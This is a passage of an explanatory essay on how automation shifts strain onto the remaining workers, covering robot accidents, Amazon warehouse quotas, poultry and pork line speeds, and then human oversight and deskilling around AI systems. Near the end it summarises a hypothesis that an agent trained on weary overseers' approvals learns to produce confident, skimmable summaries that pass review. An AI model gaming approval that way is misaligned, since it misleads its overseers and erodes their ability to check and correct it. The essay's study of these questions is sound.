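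At least 24 of the victims died during maintenance. Of the 17 whose descriptions specify the kind of maintenance, 12 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In these residual tasks, a person goes in when the robot that does the production work stops. But a stopped robot may only be waiting for a signal. One worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. Another was standing on top of a robot, looking for tools left over from maintenance, when the moulding machine began its next cycle.

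The standard precaution is lockout, which means cutting the power and locking the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. In 1984 a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without doing this. The federal public health agency, CDC (1985), reported that the robot trapped the worker against a fixed pole, a hazard that neither the victim nor the other workers seem to have recognised. Its investigators thought the barrier was probably better at stopping people who wandered in by accident than people who meant to enter. This is a serious weakness because workers who go in to clear a jam do so deliberately.

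The risk per robot has probably fallen a lot as robots have spread. Layne counts 19 deaths in one 13-year period and 22 in the next, while Ang and colleagues estimate that the number of robots per American manufacturing worker grew eightfold over three decades. Descriptions of the deaths mention maintenance in 42% of the earlier cases and 73% of the later ones, so the remaining risk may fall increasingly on the people who do repairs. But the later descriptions are also longer, which may be why more of them mention maintenance.

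Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs.

### Harm outside the plant

Robots can also harm people who no longer work near them. In Gihleb and colleagues' American data, the same one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure that reduced injuries raised drug and alcohol deaths by 10.5% and reported days of poor mental health by 14.9%. Suicides did not rise significantly. The actual increase in robots from 2005 to 2011 implies rises of about 3% in drug and alcohol deaths and 4% in days of poor mental health.

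Brookings describes a study by O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani in which each additional robot per 1,000 workers was associated with more than 8 extra deaths per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and about 4 per 100,000 women of that age. The effects were stronger in states with low minimum wages and in those with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. The most likely reason for the extra deaths is lost work. Brookings also cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that robots eliminated between 420,000 and 720,000 American manufacturing jobs from 1990 to 2014.

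The hospital data of Ang and colleagues partly match the rise in days of poor mental health. Total admissions for mental disorders fell slightly as robots spread, but among people aged 45 to 54, a 10% increase in robots raised admissions for opioid abuse by 3.2% and for suicide attempts by 1.7%. The youngest adults had fewer admissions for mental disorders.

None of these data identify people who lost a job to a robot. The opioid epidemic was also spreading through some of the same industrial areas in those years, and area averages can't fully separate its effects from those of robots. But evidence from Germany, which has more robots per worker than the United States, supports the job-loss explanation. Gihleb and colleagues found that robots had no significant effect there on psychological strain at work or on satisfaction with work and life. They cite research by Dauth and colleagues in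 which German workers in robotised industries were less likely than others to become unemployed, partly because employers retrained them. The comparison is imperfect because the German survey didn't measure deaths from drugs or alcohol. In China, where Brookings reports that robots reduced employment, a separate study found that factory workers exposed to robots had fewer illnesses and injuries but worse mental health.

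### What averages can hide

A factory's injury rate can fall without any remaining job becoming safer. Suppose a factory has 20 welders, who suffer 20 injuries per 100 workers a year, and 80 assemblers, who suffer 5 per 100. Together they have 8 injuries a year. If robots replace all the welders, the factory's rate falls from 8 per 100 workers to 5, although each assembler is as likely to get hurt as before. If the welders then find construction work as dangerous as welding, the same 100 people still have 8 injuries a year.

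Gihleb and colleagues measure injuries per worker, so their figures don't fall just because a workforce shrinks evenly, but they can fall when it loses its most dangerous jobs. Luo and colleagues tried to measure this effect in China. They estimate that people leaving employment explain only 1% of robots' effect on accidents and 1.7% of the effect on deaths, and that safer work within the same occupation mattered more.

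Data on whole areas include the welders' new jobs. But the exposure figure is an average, so a bakery in a car-making town counts as heavily exposed even if it has no robots. Data on individual workplaces can show which buildings have robots, as in the warehouse studies, but they leave out workers who have left. A picker who quits with a bad shoulder no longer appears in the employer's figures, even if the injury persists.

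Injury figures broken down by industry can count factory injuries under another sector. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 injury claims that involved robots. Of these, 98 were classed as service-sector claims because the injured people worked for temporary staffing agencies, although they were hurt in manufacturing settings. Those 98 claims are too few to explain why manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but a factory that gives its riskiest work to agency staff could look safer than it is.

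Surveys that follow individuals avoid several of these problems. The German survey kept track of people who changed jobs, and Gihleb and colleagues still based their exposure on their 1994 industry. The survey can't show the effect on people who never got a factory job. According to Dauth and colleagues, Germany's shift out of manufacturing came mainly from young people who started their careers in other sectors.

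### Replacing a task or feeding a worker

The contrast with warehouses may arise because a fenced welding robot spares workers the burns and strains of welding by taking over the task, whereas a goods-to-person robot brings a picker more items to handle. If this explanation is right, minor strains should become rarer where robots replace manual work and more common where they add to it.

The fall in physical work fits the first half. In the United States, a one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure reduced the share of people in highly physical occupations by 6.3%, and the German result is in the same direction. The second half is harder to check. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on injuries in transport or in retail and wholesale trade. But their data end in 2011, before Amazon bought Kiva, and the International Federation of Robotics excludes automated storage systems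 from its definition of an industrial robot.

Amazon's pickers don't enter the storage floor either, so the fence can't be the important difference between its warehouses and factories. Some factory robots also work with people. In Ohio, 87% of the claims involved robots with a fixed base, yet 76% involved people working with the robot. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries. Another 21% were overexertion and similar strains, a category that includes repetitive or forceful movements while loading and unloading a robot's parts. So some factory workers supply robots all day, much as Amazon's robots supply pickers, and they get some of the same injuries as the pickers.

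The Ohio data can't show how common such injuries are, because nobody knows how many people in the state worked with robots. The data also leave out workers whose claims don't mention a robot, such as a packer who strains a shoulder keeping up with a faster line. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to compare injuries among people who load robots with injuries among people in the same plants whose heavy tasks the robots took over.

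The European results suggest the explanation is at least incomplete. Robots presumably replace manual tasks in low-technology industries too, yet injuries there did not fall. If the researchers are right that these firms use robots to raise the pace of work, a robot can remove a dangerous task and leave the plant no safer, because the remaining workers have to work faster.

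## Pace, repetition and the hard cases machines hand back

A job can become more intense without anyone's hands moving faster. Suppose a picker in a traditional warehouse collects 100 items an hour, or one every 36 seconds. If search and travel take 70% of the time, the picker spends about 25 seconds walking and looking for each item and 11 seconds reaching for, lifting and scanning it. Robots then bring the shelves to the picker, and a manager raises the target to 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Handling an item still takes 11 seconds, but the break between items shrinks from about 25 seconds to one.

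### How strain builds up at a picking station

When machines bring the shelves to pickers, the pickers no longer walk between items, and their shoulders and wrists lose that time to recover. The next item is always waiting, and Allgor and colleagues explain that Amazon's software even selects which unit on which shelf will fill each order. The picker repeats one short sequence of movements all shift. The old target also stops making sense to the employer, because someone who can handle 300 items an hour but collects only 100 would stand still for most of the shift. The new target depends on how fast the machines can deliver shelves, and some Amazon workers on Reddit say it is two to three times the old one.

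A better-designed station can offset part of the strain from faster picking. But if it cuts the strain of each pick by a third while the number of picks triples, the total strain still doubles.

Strain per hour = picks per hour × strain per pick

Before: 100 × 1 = 100

After: 300 × 2/3 = 200

The picker's hourly strain doubles even though each pick has become easier. To keep it at 100, the employer would have to cut the strain of each pick to a third of its original level. Measured per item, though, strain has fallen by a third. Collecting 300 items used to take three people an hour and cause 300 units of strain, and it now takes one person an hour and causes 200 units, all of which that person bears.

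If losing the 25-second breaks makes each pick more harmful, the true increase is more than double. But the example also ignores the wear that long walks put on feet, knees and backs.

### Line speed and work per person

In slaughterhouses, researchers can study a machine's pace separately from a worker's. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) paid for two studies of whether faster lines harm workers. For the *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study (PULSE)*, Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,047 workers at 11 chicken plants whose lines gutted between 140 and 175 birds a minute. They filmed nearly half of the workers on the job and fitted about a quarter with muscle sensors, then calculated a score from how often the hands move and how hard the muscles pull. Of the workers they assessed, 81% scored above 1, which means a high risk of disorders such as carpal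 tunnel syndrome.

The speed of the gutting line made no difference to the score. The number of pieces each worker handled per minute did. The job of hanging live chickens on moving shackles shows why:

| | Slowest plants (up to 145 birds a minute) | Fastest plants (175 birds a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the hanging line, birds a minute | 148.9 | 181.8 |
| Workers on the line | 6.1 | 7.8 |
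| Birds hung per worker per minute | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Average risk score | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The fastest plants put more people on the line, so each worker hung slightly fewer birds. Across all the plants, the third of hangers with the lightest load averaged a score of 0.9, and the third with the heaviest averaged 1.8. The team estimates that a line running at 175 birds a minute needs at least nine hangers to bring the score below 1, so even the better-staffed plants were typically short of people.

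The link between piece rates and risk is partly built into the risk score, because the score depends in part on how often the hands move. Workers' reports of pain are a more independent test, and in the chicken plants about 40% of workers reported moderate to severe work-related pain in the previous year, whether their piece rates were high or low. People in pain may have quit or moved to easier jobs, which would hide a real effect, but the study can't show that they did.

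In the second study, *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues (2025) measured the same jobs at two speeds in six pork plants. The slower speed, 1,106 pigs an hour, was the legal maximum until a 2019 rule removed the limit for some plants, according to the USDA's food safety agency (FSIS, 2026). At the faster speeds, which were up to 300 pigs an hour higher, 46% of workers had a high-risk score, and each extra piece a worker handled per minute raised the odds of such a score by 7%.

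Plants could change their staffing between the two speeds, and results varied widely. At one plant, 27% of workers moved from low to high risk on the faster line, and only 3% moved the other way. At another with a similar top speed, 9% moved to high risk and 24% moved out of it. But pain was more closely tied to line speed at these pork plants than at the chicken plants. Each additional 100 pigs an hour raised the odds of moderate to severe arm or hand pain by 31%.

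The National Chicken Council's *Independent Study Finds No Correlation between Poultry Evisceration Line Speed and Worker Safety* presents the poultry result as good news for the industry. The headline is fair about the risk score, but it leaves out the 81% of workers at high risk, and the result depends on plants adding workers when they speed up their lines. According to the USDA's *Constituent Update* (2025), the department extended the plants' expiring permission to run faster lines while its incoming leaders reviewed the studies.

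The rate at which warehouse robots deliver shelves, like the speed of the gutting line, does not by itself determine how much work each person does. If robots bring twice as many shelves an hour, each picker need not work harder, provided the employer also opens twice as many stations. But companies often buy robots to employ fewer people per order, which makes extra staffing less likely.

### Amazon's internal studies of speed and injury

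*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes several internal studies in which Amazon investigated the same question in its own warehouses. The first, Project Soteria, began in 2020, after injuries had fallen by 40% in the early months of the pandemic. Amazon's analysts tested 42 possible explanations using records of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Injury rates correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the number of items each person processed per hour and the total weight they lifted.

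In some Amazon facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for slowness. The analysts suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were the cause. But the injury may instead have led to the warning, if a worker with a sore shoulder slowed down, was warned and only later reported the injury. Amazon's suspension of these warnings in March 2020 is better evidence because it applied to all workers, whatever their speed. The analysts concluded that the suspension helped reduce injuries, but Amazon changed much else that spring, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

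The Soteria team asked to keep the warnings suspended and to give workers more time off. According to Carrier Management (2024), company leaders refused because the changes might "negatively impact" productivity. The team then proposed issuing automatic warnings to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%.

A second study, Project Elderwand, tried to set a safe limit for pickers. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* puts that limit at 1,940 repetitive movements in a 10-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds, beyond which the risk of lower-back injury rises. If each pick counts as one movement, the imaginary picker who collects 300 items an hour would reach the limit after about six and a half hours. According to the Senate report, Amazon never enforced the limit, and workers said they regularly exceeded it.

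Amazon called the Senate report's main premise "fundamentally flawed" and accused the committee of twisting information to fit a false narrative. Common Dreams reports that the company considers the Soteria paper "analytically unsound", and that a second internal team had blamed the injuries on workers' "frailty". Amazon also said a pilot had shown Elderwand's proposed remedy to be "ineffective". That would justify dropping the remedy, but it doesn't show that the limit was wrong.

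Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the committee obtained only eight internal documents on the studies. It learned of the studies from testimony in Washington State, where Amazon was appealing four citations for unsafe warehouse work. The body that heard the appeal overturned the citations, and in 2024 the state said it planned to challenge the ruling.

According to one of the eight documents, an Amazon data team found in 2022 that productivity and injuries were strongly correlated at robotic sites that handle small and medium-sized goods. The correlation was weak or absent in several other parts of the business, including one group of traditional warehouses. An Amazon witness called the analysis unreliable because it left out factors such as how long people had worked there. If the result is sound, it suggests that raising the pace does more damage where robots have removed the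 walking. That would fit Burtch and colleagues' finding that strains rose more at robotic sites during peak seasons.

### The items a robot arm hands back

So far the example has assumed that every pick is alike. When robots do some of the picking, they don't take a random share of the items. Amazon's Vulcan arm uses a suction cup to pick goods from fabric shelves divided into small bins. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes how the company decides which items to give it.

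Cameras photograph the bins in advance, and software checks each item. It rules an item out if it can't recognise it, if other goods block the way, if there is too little room to lift it over the lip of the bin, or if it has no good surface for suction. Items that fail go straight to people. Before Amazon introduced this filter, Vulcan's software could not find a workable way to pick more than 60% of the items it received. With the filter, the results for January to March 2025 were:

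| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan picked the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Software found no workable plan, so Vulcan did not try | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Vulcan tried and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| System fault or trouble with the bin's elastic bands | 158 | 2.4% |
| All requests | 6,561 | 100% |

Vulcan succeeded in 91% of the extractions it attempted but completed only 71.5% of the requests it received, even after the filter had removed many of the hardest ones. People handle the requests that the filter rejects and those that Vulcan fails to complete.

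Suppose 80 of every 100 items are easy to pick, with one unit of strain each, and 20 are awkward, with three units each. The average is 1.4 units per item. If a robot takes 60 of the easy items, people are left with 20 easy and 20 awkward ones, and their average rises to 2. Total strain on people falls from 140 units to 80, but anyone who still picks the same number of items an hour bears 43% more strain per hour.

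This matters only if the items that are hard for a robot are also hard for a person, and some are. About 7% of Vulcan's requests failed because the item lay under or behind others, which a person has to move aside too. Another 8% failed because the software found no safe way to grip the item, often because only a narrow side faced outwards. But a person's fingers can pull out a thin box that a suction cup can't hold. Weight probably matters too, since Amazon designed Vulcan for items of up to 2.27 kg (5 pounds) and the heavier ones presumably stay with people.

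Selection can also work in people's favour. Amazon uses Vulcan mainly for the highest and lowest shelves, which are awkward to reach. If the robot in the example took 15 of the 20 awkward items and none of the easy ones, the average strain of the remaining picks would fall by 20%, from 1.4 units to about 1.1. People would still need the ladder for top-row items that Vulcan couldn't pick, but less often.

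The net effect depends on which of these patterns is stronger, but Park and colleagues measure the robot's success and not the strain on people. Their figures come from a single station that ran for about six hours a day on weekdays, and newer versions may do better. The engineers plan to relax the filter as Vulcan improves. People would then receive fewer items, but a larger share of them would probably be difficult.

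### A retailer that kept its quotas

Amazon's robots arrived together with high targets, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. For *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 workers in 2022 and 2023 at 16 warehouses of an American online retailer where robots did not come with high targets. Some warehouses used robots, some used conveyor belts, and in the rest workers pulled carts by hand. Quotas and actual productivity were about the same under all three systems.

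Workers at robotic sites reported less say over their work and less variety than workers at cart sites, each by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also felt less secure and less supported by their co-workers, and more of them intended to leave. Results at conveyor sites were about as bad. An employee who wrote training materials told Kowalski that new pickers could start with the robots after an hour of instruction, while the older methods required several weeks.

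Physical demands did not differ significantly between robotic and cart sites. Kowalski measured them with one question, about how much energy people had left after work, which could easily miss problems such as a sore wrist. Still, the result suggests that robots alone don't make the work more exhausting. Workers had to wait for the robot before starting the next task, so they may have kept some of the pauses that a higher target would have removed.

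The retailer used one kind of robot that travels around the warehouse with the worker or carries goods from one worker to the next, and another that brings shelves to a station, as at Amazon. People at the stations reported physical demands about 0.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than people who worked with the travelling robots. They also reported less support and less job security. This fits the idea that standing in one place is part of the problem.

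The study compared sites at one point in time, and the company did not choose the robotic sites at random. But the results held when Kowalski left out everyone who had worked at a robotic site before the robots came, so resentment of the change can't explain them.

### Whether managers or robots set the pace

Managers, not robots, set quotas and discipline workers, so one could argue that managers cause the injuries and the robots are irrelevant. Much of the evidence supports at least the first claim. Kowalski's retailer installed robots without raising its quotas. The fastest chicken plants added people to limit each hanger's load. Injuries at Amazon fell while the company was not punishing workers for being slow. An employer that saves its pickers 25 seconds of walking per item could let them rest for some of that time.

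But robots let a manager demand a faster pace. In the traditional warehouse at the start of this section, each item required 25 seconds of walking and searching. Even if handling the goods took no time, a picker could collect at most 144 items an hour, so a target of 300 would have been pointless. Once robots bring the shelves to the picker, 300 becomes achievable, and a manager under pressure to cut costs has a reason to set that target.

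Robots also make scan records easier for managers to interpret. Employers can time people without robots, since a handheld scanner records every pick, but a walking picker who scans an item late may have met a blocked aisle or searched the wrong shelf. At a station where the next shelf is already waiting, a gap between scans more clearly means that the person paused. At Kowalski's retailer, only the robots showed workers their productivity in real time.

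Kowalski also compared workers within the same building to test whether managers simply treat people differently at robotic sites. Those who worked directly with the robots reported less say and less variety than others in the building, and there was no such gap at the cart sites. A difference in management should affect everyone in a building in much the same way, so some of the narrowing of the job seems to come from the equipment itself.

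Amazon is now automating part of the manager's job too. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) summarises a June Business Insider report on the system, Full Facility Load Balancing, based on internal documents. About every three minutes, the software recalculates how many people each part of a warehouse needs and flags some workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million working hours a year, or about 3,500 full-time jobs. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and hypothetical, and said that managers remain in charge.

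Frequent moves between tasks might help workers if the tasks use different muscles. The moves might also remove the quiet spells in which people recover, since the software takes workers from teams with little to do. Moving people at short notice is easier when a job takes an hour to learn.

Managers have not always followed the software. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), also based on Business Insider's reporting, describes managers who ignored its recommendations or switched it off. They said it missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change their behaviour, and its internal plans made "hard enforcement" a goal for 2026. A floor manager might then be unable to give a tired team ten quiet minutes. The executives and engineers who write the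 software's rules would set the pace, and they may never see the team.

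## From physical work to supervision

The Amazon managers who overrode the staffing software were supervising a machine, whereas pickers do the physical work that machines don't do. Supervision fails in its own ways, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of these failures. It is based mainly on industrial plants where computers had taken over routine process control.

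### Bainbridge's control rooms

Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but still leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. In a plant, this usually means watching the automatic controls and taking over, or calling someone who can, when the controls fail.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of watching a screen, a former expert may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing when taking over. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early for their shift to develop it, but there is no time for that in an emergency. And because something has already gone wrong, the operator needs more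 skill than on an ordinary day.

Companies install a computer to control a process because it does so better than a person. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check each of its decisions. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". People also can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

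Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would never gain those skills. The proposed remedies included hands-on control during every shift or practice on a simulator. For failures that unfold within seconds, only an automatic response would be fast enough. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

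*Ironies of Automation* is a short essay that draws on other people's studies, and later research on pilots supports only part of it. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. People need these same abilities to oversee AI systems.

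### From picking to oversight, step by step

One can extend the redistribution thesis from the shop floor to AI oversight like this:

1. Overseeing an AI system is a residual task.
2. The work that people keep is difficult or tedious.
3. The amount of overseeing grows with the machine's output.
4. The overseer can't set that amount.
5. So strain and error concentrate on the overseer.

Oversight is only partly work left over after automation. Pickers reached into shelves before the robots came, but reading an AI system's log of actions is a new task. Programmers' work combines old and new tasks. They have long reviewed each other's code, and *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed professional engineers over time, describes a shift towards directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and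 colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to choose and train people. An employer that creates a new role can decide how many hours it involves and what tools it provides, so bad working conditions are easier to avoid in a new oversight job than in leftover work.

"Difficult or tedious" covers two different jobs. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and 20 are wrong. If it sends a doctor only the 50 it rates as least certain, and 15 of the wrong ones are among them, the doctor gets hard cases and finds errors in almost a third of them. A doctor who must approve all 1,000 does mostly routine work and finds at most one error per 50 prescriptions. The other five errors never reach the first doctor, and the second may miss them out of boredom. People also keep some tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Bainbridge mentions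 tasks that cost too much to automate, and dangerous systems that the public won't accept without a person in them.

Whether oversight grows with output depends on staffing, as it did on the chicken lines:

Checks per overseer = outputs × share checked / number of overseers

If an AI system produces 100 code changes a day and five people check them all, each person checks 20. When output triples, the employer can pay for ten more reviewers. It can instead keep the same five and check only a third of the changes, which exposes the software's users to errors in the rest, or have each reviewer check 60 a day, with a third of the time for each. Utah's prescription programmes reduce the share of prescriptions that doctors check as the number of patients grows.

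Some overseers do set their own pace. A programmer who asks an AI system for code, for example, decides when to ask for more. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual control on night shifts when no managers were there. Bainbridge also cites a preliminary study in which operators of easily controlled processes had less stress and better health, while operators of fast-changing processes had more stress and worse health. The fourth premise fits someone who must clear a queue much better than it fits a programmer working alone, though an employer's targets can take away the freedom the software allows.

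Even if all four premises hold, total errors may fall. Suppose people working by hand make 5 mistakes in every 100 cases, while a machine makes 2 and an overseer catches one. Mistakes per case have fallen by 80%, but the overseer could have stopped every one that remains. The total number of mistakes rises only if output grows more than fivefold. This example assumes the overseer never makes things worse. Vu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people intervened more often than necessary when the automation was much better than they were, because they felt they were contributing too little.

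### Where the comparison breaks down

A picker with a strained wrist feels the injury and has a reason to slow down, and the employer may have to log it. When an overseer misses a wrong prescription, the patient suffers and the overseer may never find out. Overseers therefore get less feedback than pickers, and their employers have no equivalent of the injury log. Overseers also risk blame they may not deserve. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it.

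Attention also recovers faster than injured tendons. A break or a night's sleep can restore a tired overseer, whereas many injured Amazon workers needed weeks off work or on light duty. Breaks and job rotation should therefore help overseers more than pickers.

An employer can sometimes replace an overseer with software. Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms to detect rare faults because people are bad at watching for them, and a program that tests AI-written code is a modern equivalent. Someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Robots can also replace pickers, as Amazon's Vulcan arm partly does, but copying a program is much cheaper than building another arm.

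Skill is an exception to this quick recovery. If it fades over months of disuse, a short break won't restore it, and the loss could build up like a repetitive strain. The best-known evidence comes from medicine.

### Endoscopists without their AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others.

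The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one cancer or adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
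| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the doctors also found less with the software on than they had before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become less careful even when using the software, or the patients had changed.

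The mix of patients may well have changed after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. Examinations of the kind in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The team had no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, so it can't rule out that the doctors worked faster. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which may partly reflect a return to normal after a few unusually good months.

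It is also unclear whether patients were worse off. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to show that the missed growths were harmless.

The doctors' "deskilling" is more plausibly explained by a change in attention than by a loss of skill. They averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and the data include only about 39 AI-assisted examinations for each of them. Budzyń and colleagues argue that gradual changes over time are unlikely to explain their results, because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument counts against a loss of skill. They also suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Doctors might recover from that quickly,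 whereas lost skill would take retraining.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better trial that could tell the two apart. Researchers would give a checking tool to teams in random order and test people without it on comparable cases. They would also randomly assign some people extra practice to learn whether it prevents a decline.

Years of disuse probably erode skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had relied on automated (non-AI) software for over a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In radiation oncology, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports a loss of skill both in planning treatments by hand and in checking their quality. That evidence is more directly relevant to oversight, but it rests largely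 on staff's own accounts.

### Programmers who never learn the code

Newer evidence from programming mostly concerns Bainbridge's prediction that later generations would never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library new to them. A random half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

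Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who didn't, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to find errors.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write or debug most of their code averaged below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more. But the largest of these groups had only seven people, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more. In a separate experiment with 55 participants, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the AI group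 remembered less of its work and that the gap was still there two days later.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing oversight by measuring whether people understand code that an AI system wrote for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent, which edits the code itself, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Agent users finished faster and more accurately but understood their own programs much less well. When both groups had to extend their programs without the agent, the agent users did little better than the chatbot users, despite starting from better code.

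The comprehension test was somewhat unfair to the agent users, because half of it asked what they remembered of code they could no longer see, whereas a reviewer can normally look at the code. The agent users also showed no clear disadvantage on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which are arguably the closest to what a reviewer has to judge. The experiment therefore shows that people know less about code they didn't write, but it is weaker evidence that they can't check it.

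Other results suggest that using AI does not always weaken people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In another trial, with about 1,000 school students, an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17%, but a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable drop. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023, which found that experienced programmers' overall productivity did not change, while less experienced programmers produced more and better work. ChatGPT was then only a few months old, so the ban is weak evidence about people who have relied on AI for years.

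AI assistance can clearly prevent people from learning, and how much it does so probably depends on how they use it. The evidence that it takes away skills they already have is much weaker.

### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who oversee AI agents have to approve plans, follow many intermediate steps and foresee what might go wrong. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept their knowledge fresh. As their judgement weakens, they approve the agent's plans more readily.

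If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, the agent can learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. These summaries make careful checking less likely, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence of success. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a real system.

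Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from people who used AI to write, code or make decisions, and little of it tracks overseers over time. It doesn't show that overseeing itself erodes skill. In the plants Bainbridge described, operators lost their skill because they no longer ran the process, and they would have lost it just as surely if they had been away from work. If lack of practice is the cause, overseers who regularly do the task themselves should stay competent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice, so the disagreement is mainly about their slogan.

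One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tools do differ, but people also adapt. Vu and colleagues cite research in which automation first added to people's mental workload and the extra load shrank as they learned. However, getting used to a tool may make the work feel easier without making anyone better at spotting its mistakes.

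Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that a person needs judgement to assess an explanation, which may itself be wrong or bias the reader. No interface can make up for a shift that is too long, either.

The last objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with human wishes that nobody needs to oversee them. Critics of this view reply that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require human oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will achieve this alignment, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less critical. That is a good reason not to rely on user approval alone, but a weaker reply to the idea that software could take over much of the checking. Such a shift would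 leave human overseers with fewer cases and even less practice.

### Three predictions

If the pattern from the shop floor carries over to people who oversee AI systems, three predictions follow. Any one of them could be false without affecting the others.

1. More output strains overseers. When a machine produces more and the employer neither adds people nor checks a smaller share, overseers should report a heavier workload or spend less time on each check. The prediction fails if they can check far more with no loss of quality and no extra effort.

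2. Overseers miss rare failures. They should catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare than when the same errors are common, and do worse as a long watch goes on. The prediction fails if detection depends only on how hard an error is to see.

3. Rewards favour speed over checking. Employers can easily count the cases someone clears, but an error that nobody caught may never come to light. Overseers whose pay or standing depends on that count should check less carefully than those whose employers also look for missed errors. The prediction fails if changing the rewards changes neither the time they spend nor the errors they catch.

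## Workload when machines produce more than people can check

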